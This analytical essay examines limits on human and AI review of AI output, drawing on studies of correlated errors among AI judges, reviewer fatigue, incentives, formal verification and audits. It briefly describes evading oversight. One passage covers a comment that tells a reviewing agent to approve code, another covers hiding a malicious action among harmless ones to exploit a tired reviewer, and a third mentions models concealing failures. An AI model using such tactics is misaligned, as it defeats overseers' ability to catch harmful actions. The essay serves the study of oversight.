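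Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They sorted 130 models into five bands by ability and compared each with models from other developers in its band. The overlap in mistakes, after allowing for chance, grew with ability. They also found that AI judges are lenient towards models that resemble them. One Qwen model, acting as judge, marked a smaller Qwen model correct on 71% of questions and a Llama model on 67%, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate. So as AI systems improve, adding a second AI reviewer may help less, even if each reviewer misses fewer mistakes.

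Gorbett and colleagues studied a task closer to review, in which two models judge whether the same statements are true. A common precaution is to choose the second reviewer from a different model family. With one method of reading the models' internal states, this lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a company would usually gain more by choosing accurate reviewers than by choosing unrelated ones. The study used fixed statements, and the researchers warn that errors may correlate more when one model judges what another has written.

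How quickly the returns fall is clearest in Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli measured φ at 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 votes. The first five were already worth nearly 2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items and its best member alone on 71.8%. On two other sets of items, the best member beat the panel.

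This is a hard case for AI judges, because people often disagree about such sentences and Kohli counted any departure from the human majority as an error. Majority voting also lets weak judges outvote a strong one, which can't happen if any single reviewer can block an output. So the figure of 2.2 votes probably doesn't carry over to code review. Still, when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 91% of the time, so unanimity among AI reviewers is weaker evidence than it looks.

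None of these correlations can show whether there are faults that every reviewer misses, but Chen's measurements come closer. All 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while the pairwise correlations predicted only about 2%. All the models failed on 7.9% of programming tasks, which Chen graded by running the code, and on 12.7% of graduate-level science questions without answer options. This looks more like a true blind spot than a smooth range of difficulty, although 17 problems is a small number and a few wrong answer keys would produce the same pattern. Chen also measured problem-solving rather than reviewing, and a model that can't solve a problem may still recognise a bad solution.

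### The case for ending mandatory human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus argues that AI agents should review code and that people should no longer have to approve every change. He claims that agents can serve every purpose of code review, including finding defects, enforcing standards and spreading knowledge through a team, and can do so more cheaply. He adds that a person reads the changed lines, while an agent can also read the full files, the tests and the history of each function, then fix a fault and rerun the tests.

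His second claim is that having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. Real scrutiny would take too long, so reviewers approve code because it looks right and passes its tests. The company then has a review queue that gives it very little assurance. Finally, he argues that reviewing routine changes is no longer worth the time it takes. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, and the defects that only a person would catch are becoming rarer.

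Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must be liable. Agents would also escalate to humans any changes they were unsure about. His proposal is therefore the third arrangement in the table, with AI doing a large share of the work.

The blind-spot example supports much of this. Suppose again that 1% of outputs contain a failure and each failure costs £2,000. Without AI reviewers, a human review that finds 80% of failures is worth £16 per output. After a large panel of AI reviewers has removed every failure it can detect, only a tenth of the failures are left. Even if people still find 80% of these, the review is now worth only £1.60. If a review costs £5, it was worth doing before the panel was added but no longer is. But if a failure costs £1 million, the review is still worth £800 after the panel has finished,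 and more AI labour cannot replace it. Both conclusions agree with Monperrus, provided the company can tell in advance which changes could do £1 million of damage.

Monperrus's evidence is weaker than his reasoning. He relies on agents' success at resolving real software issues and on studies of automated review comments, and he reports no new data. He acknowledges that without a benchmark of changes with known defects, claims about which reviewer is better "rest on proxy evidence". To reduce missed defects, he recommends running several independent agents and requiring them to agree. Kohli and Chen's measurements suggest that several such agents are equivalent to far fewer independent ones, and Monperrus lists correlated failure as an open research question.

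He warns that someone who submits code can hide instructions in a comment that tell a reviewing agent to approve the code, a danger the example leaves out. Text that fools one copy of a model will probably fool the other copies, so an attacker could create a shared blind spot on purpose.

### Checking the checker

The opposing argument is that an AI reviewer's approval justifies confidence only if someone knows how often the reviewer misses failures. If that knowledge comes from a second AI system, someone must also know how often the second system misses them. Gorbett and colleagues observe that AI oversight rests on the assumption that the checker and the system it checks fail differently, and that almost nobody tests this assumption. If both systems make the same mistake, the checker will not flag it.

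Comparing AI reviewers doesn't solve this problem. Suppose there are 100 faults and two AI reviewers with the shared blind spot described above. Each finds 80, with 71 in common. If their errors were independent, that overlap would imply 80 × 80 / 71, or about 90 faults in total. The estimate leaves out the ten faults that neither can detect. Together the reviewers find 89, so a manager who trusted the estimate would think they had found nearly everything.

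As a general claim, though, the objection is too strong. It applies equally to human reviewers, whose detection rates few companies have measured. A poor checker can still be useful if its detection rate is known. If an AI reviewer catches only 1% of failures but reads a million outputs and finds nothing, the corrected rule of three still bounds the failure rate at 0.03%. The calculation does not hold for failures that the AI reviewer can never recognise.

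A modest amount of human work can also stop the regress. People can plant 300 known failures among the outputs, and if the AI reviewer catches all of them, its miss rate for failures of that kind is below 1%. This takes the same effort whether the AI reviewer then reads ten thousand outputs or ten million. But the test is only as good as the planted failures, and people will tend to plant the kinds they already know about.

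AI labour can find some shared errors without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as the claims that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If two models both accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are as consistent as correct ones. Contradictions exposed between 5% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the models and on how the researchers extracted their judgements. They also trained a detector to rank the statements that two models agreed on by how likely they were to be shared mistakes, which could help people decide which statements to check first. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.82 on familiar kinds of statement but only about 0.65 on new ones.

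Kohli cites a theorem by Dorner and colleagues about estimating a model's accuracy from a few human labels and many AI judgements. If the judge is no more capable than the model it judges, no statistical correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. For this task, unlimited AI labour from such a judge therefore helps no more than doubling human review capacity would. Li and colleagues reduced the number of careful labels by more, but they were estimating the chance of meeting a new kind of failure.

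### Radiologists with AI support

Breast cancer screening provides the best evidence on adding AI when the number of experts is fixed. Many programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes programmes that are short of radiologists while guidelines extend screening to more age groups.

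*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. The AI system therefore replaced the second reader on most mammograms, but it never cleared a woman by itself.

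| Outcome | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of trials in which doctors worked with AI, describes a mammogram screening trial in which radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with AI support. The same radiologists could therefore read about 1.8 times as many mammograms and still find a larger share of the cancers. Cancers that appear between screenings are the most important test of safety, because they include some that readers missed. There were 12% fewer of these with AI support. That difference could easily be chance, but the trial did show that AI support was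 not substantially worse on this measure.

The trial's design also limits the gain. Every mammogram still needs one human reading instead of two, so even a perfect AI system could not cut readings by much more than half. The 44% reduction is already most of what this design allows. Going further would require letting the AI system clear some mammograms without a human reading, which this trial didn't test.

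*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier trial in which two radiologists read every mammogram, and those with a high AI score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This improved on conventional reading but added to the doctors' work. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a simulation with data from five British screening services, in which replacing the second reader with Google's AI system cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%.

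These gains are possible because radiologists and AI systems miss partly different cancers. In the British data, the AI system flagged a quarter of the cancers that had appeared between screenings. But some cancers leave little to see. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) report in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* that when radiologists looked back at the mammograms of 119 women whose cancers had appeared between screenings, they found no visible sign in 69% of them. Better AI doesn't necessarily help with these. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of one screening system. The newer version improved mostly on the cancers that radiologists were already finding. It gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, while the share for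 cancers that appeared between screenings stayed at about 45%.

Mammography is in some ways an easy case for AI review because the task is narrow, the correct answer is usually known within a couple of years, and tumours don't adapt to the reader. Sánchez found less benefit in open-ended diagnosis. In the one randomised trial of it, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors who had access to it made almost no use of its advantage.

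### The Yale trial of professionals with chatbots

A larger trial at Yale found something similar. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers short professional tasks, and randomly assigned them one of 13 AI models or none. Expert graders marked the results out of 7. On analysis and writing tasks, people without AI averaged 3.5. Models working alone scored about half a point higher for each tenfold increase in training compute, and the best scored above 6. People who used a model averaged about 4.35, whether the model was weak or strong.

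People therefore improved the weakest models' work and made the strongest models' work worse. If output is measured by the quality of the result, better AI had a marginal product of roughly zero while a person was in charge. Returns were even flatter than those on the left-hand side of the first table of elasticities.

*Human Review as the AI Bottleneck* (Fuqua, 2026) presents the trial as evidence that human reviewers edit strong work back towards the average, but the participants were not reviewers. They had a task to do and could consult a chatbot, but were not given the model's finished answer to approve or reject. Some may have asked it for very little. Merali paid a bonus for any grade of 5 or more, so raising a 5 to a 6 earned nothing extra, and people seem to have used better models mainly to finish sooner. Time per task fell by about 8% for each year of progress in the models. The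 graders measured general quality and did not assess whether anyone caught a dangerous mistake.

The result isn't universal either. Merali's earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), reports a similar trial with 300 professional translators. Their grades did rise with the model's computing power, by 0.18 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. Translators may find it easier to see that a suggestion is better than their own attempt. The Yale trial suggests a risk in having AI assist human reviewers, because an AI's correct comment only helps if the person reading it can tell that it is correct. A reviewer who can approve or reject work but not rewrite it wouldn't drag good work down to an average level, though they might reject it.

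### Reviewing the specification instead

Formal verification changes what people have to review. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program must or must not do. An AI system then writes a proof that the program satisfies it, and a proof checker accepts or rejects the proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the AI system writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the system can try again. People have to trust the checker, but it is a small, verified program that they can examine once instead of examining every new AI reviewer. This is probably the best available answer to the regress objection.

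In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote 13 million lines of machine-checked proof in 11 days. Experts had needed months to check Andrew Wiles's original 129 pages. Because a machine checks the new proof, people don't need to read it. They only have to confirm that the final theorem and its definitions correctly state Fermat's Last Theorem.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) applies the method to ordinary software. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs, and used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines. They cover the compiled code that a processor runs, so they also catch bugs introduced in compilation.

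The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library random inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software converted these tests into formal statements, and Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a crash. In the process, it found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. Because the proof covers every input up to that size, it includes those an attacker might choose. A billion random inputs without a crash would bound the crash rate at about three in a billion, but only for random inputs.

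Once a specification exists, AI labour can replace almost all human checking of the property it describes. If the code changes, an AI system can write a new proof, and people don't have to read anything unless the specification changes too. Human review then grows with the number of properties a company wants guaranteed, rather than with the number of outputs.

A proof guarantees only what its specification covers. A library proven never to crash can still return the wrong answer. To rule that out, someone has to define the right answer. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows an existing public standard, which supplied that definition. Much of the AI work that people worry about has no such standard. Nobody knows how to write a specification for a sound research conclusion or for honest advice, so people still have to read the output or trust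 another AI system to do so.

Relying on specifications also concentrates the risk of human error, because a reviewer who overlooks a gap in a specification lets through every program with a fault in that gap, each with a valid proof attached, rather than a single faulty output. It therefore makes sense to spend far more human time on a specification than on any single output, and a company that no longer has to read the code has time to do this. If AI systems also start writing the specifications, and do so faster than people can read them, the company will be short of reviewers again.

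## Whether human review capacity is fixed

Human review capacity can change, although the arguments so far have held it constant, as Ricardo held land constant. Unlike land, reviewers can get tired, lose interest or forget how to do the work. A company can also train more of them.

### Rare failures are easier to miss

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that their searchers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% of them did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

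If reviewers of AI output also miss a larger share of failures when failures are rarer, the detection rate will tend to fall as AI systems improve. On Wolfe's figures, better AI would still leave fewer undetected failures. Out of 1,000 outputs, reviewers would miss 35 failures if 500 outputs were faulty and 3 if 10 were. That 50-fold drop in failures would reduce undetected failures only about 12-fold.

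The gain could disappear when failures are even rarer. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports on a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the items appeared in exactly 1% and 0.15% of searches, players would miss 0.8 of the more common items per 1,000 searches and 1.1 of the rarer ones. This comparison is rough because the rare items were different objects and may have been harder to recognise.

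Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to study how searchers change when targets become rare. Their criterion, which is how much evidence they want before reporting a target, rose sharply. Their sensitivity, which is how well they can tell targets from everything else, showed no consistent change.

Raising the criterion for objecting can by itself make a reviewer miss much more faulty work. Suppose a reviewer's suspicion averages 0 for good work and 2.5 for faulty work, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A reviewer who objects to anything above 1.25 misses 11% of the faulty work and wrongly objects to 11% of the good work. One who objects only above 2 misses 31% and wrongly objects to 2%. If both mistakes were equally harmful, raising the criterion would make sense when failures are rare,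 because most suspicious-looking work would then be good. It becomes a problem when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as it usually does in safety review.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when searchers were told after every trial whether they had been right, probably because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. Reviewers of AI work rarely get such prompt feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the effect for them. Expertise made no detectable difference. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which may be a sign of publication bias, although the researchers doubt that bias alone could explain the result. All the experiments involved searching images or displays, and the effect may differ for reading code.

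Researchers disagree to some extent about how hard it is to reduce misses of rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that it is easy. Van Wert and colleagues (2009) replied that searchers often miss some kinds of rare target even when they can correct their answers. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses to lapses of attention. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and that the only one that raised detection was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and searchers received feedback. The bursts also produced more false alarms, which in AI review would use up reviewers' time.

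### Deferring to the AI system

Reviewers may also accept an AI system's judgement instead of forming their own, a tendency called automation bias. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the AI's suggestion was misleading.

The earlier estimate that AI comments could raise reviewers' detection rate from 80% to as much as 96% assumed that people would still find 80% of the failures the AI reviewer missed. If they trust the work when the AI flags nothing, and find only 20% of those failures, the combined detection rate is 84%. If they stop looking for them, it is 80%, the same as without AI.

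A more accurate AI system can make people less careful. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. According to Ethan Mollick's account, quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

### Paying for attention

Reviewers who can stay alert may still have little reason to. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, two Wharton professors, found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative.

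Suppose a careful review costs the reviewer £5 worth of effort and finds 80% of faulty outputs, and the company pays a bonus for each output that turns out to be correct. If 10% of the AI system's outputs are faulty, careful review raises the chance of earning the bonus by 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least £62.50 to make the effort worthwhile. The minimum rises to £625 if 1% are faulty and £6,250 if 0.1% are. The company would have to pay this on nearly every output, because nearly every output is correct anyway.

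Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the pay needed to sustain any given effort grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI system's error rate. More elaborate bonuses that depend only on accuracy also require more pay as p falls, but for reviewers who are indifferent to risk, the proven minimum grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. When p falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p grows a hundredfold while its logarithm only triples, so a well-designed bonus might limit the increase in pay considerably.

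The theorem assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort, and that the company can't see how hard they work. Real reviewers also have professional pride, and a company can at least check whether they opened the file. So the bonuses needed are probably much smaller than in the example, but the incentive to put in less effort still grows as the AI system improves.

Yin and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't depend on p. The company plants faulty outputs whose correct answers it knows, and pays reviewers a bonus for each one they catch and correct. If 5% of outputs are planted failures, a bonus of £125 makes the careful review in the example worthwhile. The expected cost is £5 per output, however reliable the AI system is. Reviewers would also see failures more often. But planted failures take up review time, and reviewers must not be able to tell them from real ones.

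Better incentives can also slow people down. In an experiment in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), bonuses that varied with the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI, but they increased mental effort and people completed fewer tasks. A company that used them for review would get fewer but better reviews. Some of these bonuses also made people rely less on AI when it was clearly the better judge.

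Companies may decide that keeping human reviewers vigilant isn't worth the cost. They might rely on the AI system alone, delay adopting it, or even prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. The Wharton summary suggests that AI with predictable weaknesses would be cheaper to oversee, because people could concentrate on the tasks where they expect it to fail.

### When more referrals make review worse

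Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who gets tired. An automated guard scores each action that a coding agent proposes. It lets low-risk actions run and refers the rest to a person. The chance that the person catches a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of items reviewed so far:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

In the model, the reviewer's detection rate is 100% for the first C items, where C is the reviewer's capacity. It then falls by two percentage points with each further item until it reaches 20%, which is at the 90th item if the capacity is 50. Turan labelled 83 of 125 actions as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking, then applied the model to all 125.

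| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through with full referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 50, the reviewer and guard stop 78% of dangerous actions at 72% referral, but only 61% at full referral. The returns to extra referrals are therefore negative, whereas in the earlier example with fixed capacity, extra output left the number of failures caught unchanged.

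Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. The paper acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption and that nobody has fitted the curve to real reviewers. Turan also assumed, generously, that fresh reviewers miss nothing.

The result also depends on the order of review. Even the most tired reviewer in the model catches 20% of dangerous actions, which is better than letting them run unreviewed, so extra referrals can do harm only if they are reviewed before more dangerous ones. If the reviewer always started with the riskiest actions, referring everything would be at least as safe as referring some. A reviewer could do this with a batch of finished work, but not with an agent that asks for permission as it goes.

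An attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, a cautious guard refers 88% of the harmless actions, and the malicious action has a 40% chance of approval when hidden among 50 harmless ones. With a guard that refers only 26% of harmless actions, that chance stays at zero until there are about 100 harmless actions. With about 250, the attacker succeeds 80% of the time against either guard.

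### Training the next reviewers

Over a longer period, AI labour could reduce the number of people who are competent to review. Gan argues that people learn to judge work largely by doing it, making mistakes and finding out what a correct result requires. If AI systems take over junior work, they also take away this training. Gan describes the number of senior evaluators, S, with

S(t + 1) = (1 − δ) × S(t) + μ × N(t − L),

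where δ is the share who leave each year, N is the number of novices, L is the number of years a novice takes to become senior and μ is the share who do.

If companies halved junior hiring today, the number of senior evaluators would stay the same for L years, the time a novice takes to become senior, and then fall gradually towards half its old level. With Gan's illustrative departure rate of 3.3% a year, half of that fall would take about 21 years. If L is ten, a quarter of the evaluators would be gone after about 31 years. The decline is too slow to affect a company's plans for its next few models, but rebuilding the supply would also be slow.

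Gan says the prediction is untested. A test for an early effect on young workers' employment found none, although it could not detect a fall in hiring. Other researchers whom Gan cites found that after late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in occupations exposed to AI, relative to others. But occupations exposed to AI are often also suited to remote work, and in one study of hiring, the apparent effect of AI shrank sharply once the researchers accounted for this.

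Existing experts could lose skill much sooner. The best-known evidence comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish endoscopy centres before and after the centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after.

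The comparison was observational, not randomised. The two patient groups differed in sex and sedation use. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but others may remain. They did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much doctors find. The number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed. In a review of the medical evidence, Sánchez found no other study that directly measured deskilling.

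A Norwegian trial has since found no such effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
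|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly better or worse after using AI than before, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients. For experienced doctors, the data are consistent with a fall of at most 24% in the odds of finding a polyp, compared with an estimated fall of 31% in Poland. But the two studies measured different things, because the Polish centres were still using AI for other patients. Their doctors may have relied on it in a way that fades once it is gone. Current evidence neither establishes nor rules out lasting deskilling among experienced doctors.

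The evidence is somewhat stronger for people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks with an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group was not significantly faster, and it scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Anthropic reports that the gap was largest on questions about finding errors, which is the skill a reviewer most needs.

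How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use. Average scores were between 65% and 86% in the three that involved asking for explanations or working through the ideas, and between 24% and 39% in the other three. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. The test also came right after a task of at most 35 minutes, so it is weak evidence about what happens over several years at work.

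Other research also distinguishes using AI to learn from using it to avoid the work. In the logic-puzzle experiment from *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help did worse once that help was gone. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers and found patterns consistent with AI harming skill when it replaces practice and helping when it supports it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that current evidence does not prove AI is eroding learning at scale.

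A company could keep its reviewers in practice by giving them some work without AI. *The Institutional Window* calculates the share of cases they would need to handle this way as

h = γ / (φπ + γ),

where π is the AI system's failure rate, γ is how fast skill fades and φ is how fast people learn from failures. If φ is ten times γ, people have to work on half of all cases unaided when the AI system fails 10% of the time, and on 91% when it fails 1% of the time. A better AI system gives people fewer failures to learn from, so they need more practice elsewhere. For radiology, the paper's estimate is more than nine cases in ten, which would cancel most of the time that AI saves. That seems too pessimistic, since pilots and surgeons also practise on simulated cases, and a company could use old failures in the same way.

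### Hiring, retraining and better tools

A company can also increase its review capacity, and the question is whether it can do so fast enough. Naito compares a review load that grows by a fixed percentage each year with capacity that grows more slowly. If the load grows at rate g, capacity stays constant and a company starts with s times the capacity it needs, the load reaches capacity after

ln(s) / ln(1 + g) years.

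At 30% growth, doubling capacity delays that moment by 2.6 years, whatever the starting point. Slowing the growth instead multiplies the time remaining:

| Change | Years left, starting with twice the capacity needed | Years left, starting with ten times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 8.8 |
| Double the capacity | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Halve growth in load, to 15% a year | 5.0 | 16.5 |
| Cut growth in load to 5% a year | 14.2 | 47.2 |
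| Expand capacity by 20% a year | 8.7 | 28.8 |
| Expand capacity by 30% a year | no limit | no limit |

Slowing growth delays a review shortage far longer if the slowdown is large or the company acts early. If a company has only twice the review capacity it needs, doubling that capacity delays the shortage slightly longer than halving growth does. If its reviewers are already fully occupied, slower growth alone can't delay the shortage, but it makes the shortage worsen more slowly.

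Steady hiring also helps more than Naito's emphasis on the limits of extra capacity might suggest. If the work needing review grows 30% a year, a company that starts with twice the capacity it needs, and each year adds reviewers equal to half its original staff, can keep up for about nine years. But 30% is slow growth by current standards. Anthropic has reported an eightfold rise in merged code per engineer since 2024, which is roughly 180% a year. At that rate, doubling review capacity delays the shortfall by about eight months.

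As AI labour takes over writing code, engineers can spend more of their time reviewing it. If they used to spend 10 to 15% of their hours on review, as Monperrus estimates, moving all of their hours into review would raise capacity roughly seven- to tenfold. That would match only about two years of growth at 180% a year, and the company could do it only once. Engineers would also lose the practice of writing code, which, according to Gan, is how they learned to judge it.

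Better tools could make a lasting difference if they kept improving as fast as output grew. Naito assumes that AI assistance speeds up reviewers only by a limited factor, so in his model it only postpones the shortage. This assumption is fair for an AI system that marks suspicious passages but leaves people to read everything, though less so for methods that remove the need to read each output, such as machine-checked proofs, which Naito excludes from his analysis. Where people still have to judge the work themselves, reviewers would have to keep getting faster or more numerous without reviewing less carefully.

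### Limiting the flow

The other way to prevent a shortage is to limit how much work arrives. Naito's scheme for patent offices and similar institutions combines the cap on reviewers' hours mentioned earlier with an estimate of each submission's burden. The estimate is based on features a computer can count, such as length and number of references. Short, ordinary submissions would go straight into the queue. For unusually burdensome submissions, and those from people who had used up their allowance, a verified person would have to spend time waiting. A fee would be simpler, but Naito argues that any fee high enough to deter a rich company would exclude many other people.

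The scheme doesn't judge which submissions are good, because that would take reviewers' time or require another AI system that someone would have to check. People could still game it, for instance by using AI to make a long document shorter but denser. In simulations with assumed inputs, the scheme delayed the shortage by a median of three years compared with better supervision alone. In most simulations, this advantage disappeared if the scheme's effect wore off within about six years. Naito presents it as a way to gain time.

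One objection is that limits deny people access. Naito answers that a right to submit is not a right to an immediate decision, just as hospitals accept all patients but treat the most urgent first. Another objection is that wealthy applicants will get round the limits. They could pay people to wait for them, but each extra submission would still take somebody's time.

A harder objection is that limits are unnecessary if AI makes fewer mistakes than people do. Naito replies that high-stakes work should be judged by the total number of serious failures, which rises if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. That is true, but it leaves out the value of the extra work. In the earlier example, a failure did harm equal to 50 times the value of an output, yet each further unreviewed output still brought a net gain. Limits are easier to justify where a single failure could be catastrophic.

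An AI company can limit the work sent to its reviewers more easily than a patent office can, because it decides how many agents to run. The main deterrent is the risk of falling behind competitors, which is an argument for rules that apply to all of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but proposed one such rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

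Such a wait would give reviewers more time, even if their number stayed the same. In 60 to 90 days, 250 people could do about 490,000 to 740,000 ten-minute reviews. If they found no failures and could recognise every failure they saw, they could put an upper bound of four to six in a million on the model's failure rate. This would be much better evidence than a few days of testing, but it would not rule out rarer failures or ones the model conceals.

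A single wait would only postpone the growth in AI output, but repeated waits would slow it. If a much stronger model would otherwise arrive every six months, adding a 75-day wait each time would reduce the number of new generations in three years from six to about four. The slowdown would be smaller if developers used the waiting time for other work on the next model.

Waiting also delays whatever good the stronger model could do, including any help with safety research, and puts companies that comply behind any that don't. The right length for the wait is hard to set in advance. If each generation of models produces work that takes longer to check, a wait that is long enough for one generation will be too short for a later one unless the number of reviewers grows too.

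## Evidence from financial audits

Audit firms are short of reviewers every winter. Most companies close their books on 31 December and need audited accounts within about three months, so the work arrives all at once while the number of trained auditors hardly changes. The firms can't skip clients, because each one needs a signed opinion. Accounting researchers have used this seasonal shortage to study how heavier workloads affect checking.

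### How firms staff an audit

In a typical audit, junior auditors gather evidence, for instance by matching invoices to payments. Seniors and managers do the harder tests and review the juniors' work. An engagement partner takes responsibility for the opinion and signs it, and a separate review partner checks the quality of the whole audit.

Korean law requires firms to disclose the hours that each rank spends. Heo, Kwon and Tan (2021), in *Auditors' Responses to Workload Imbalance and the Impact on Audit Quality*, collected these figures for 1,016 audits of listed companies for the 2014 financial year. The average audit took 1,491 hours, of which 493 came after the year had ended:

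| Rank | Hours after year end | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Review partners | 7.5 | 2% |
| Engagement partners | 36.4 | 7% |
| Seniors and managers | 313.1 | 63% |
| Juniors | 112.9 | 23% |
| Specialists who are not auditors | 23.2 | 5% |

Partners' time is scarce because a firm has few partners and nobody else can sign. Seniors' time is scarce because it takes about three years to become a senior, and auditors tend to leave their firm three to six years after joining. A firm that is short of seniors in January can't train more by February. The table also shows that seniors do much of the fieldwork themselves, so a shortage of seniors limits both the collection and the review of evidence, and a partner's review at the end can't make up for evidence that nobody collected.

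### The busy season

Researchers can rarely see how good an audit was, so they look for signs in the accounts. One sign is abnormal accruals, the part of a company's non-cash profit that a statistical model can't explain from the company's circumstances. Large abnormal accruals may mean that managers stretched the accounting rules and the auditor let them, or just that the company had an unusual year. A restatement, a correction to published accounts, is a clearer sign of a failed audit, but it happens only if someone later finds the error.

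López and Peters (2012), in *The Effect of Workload Compression on Audit Quality*, studied 8,384 annual observations of companies from 2006 to 2009. Companies with a December year end had larger abnormal accruals and were more likely to meet or beat certain earnings benchmarks. Companies that choose December may differ in other ways, so this comparison is weak on its own. But both patterns were stronger when more of the auditor's other clients shared the same year end, which is harder to explain by the company's choice of date.

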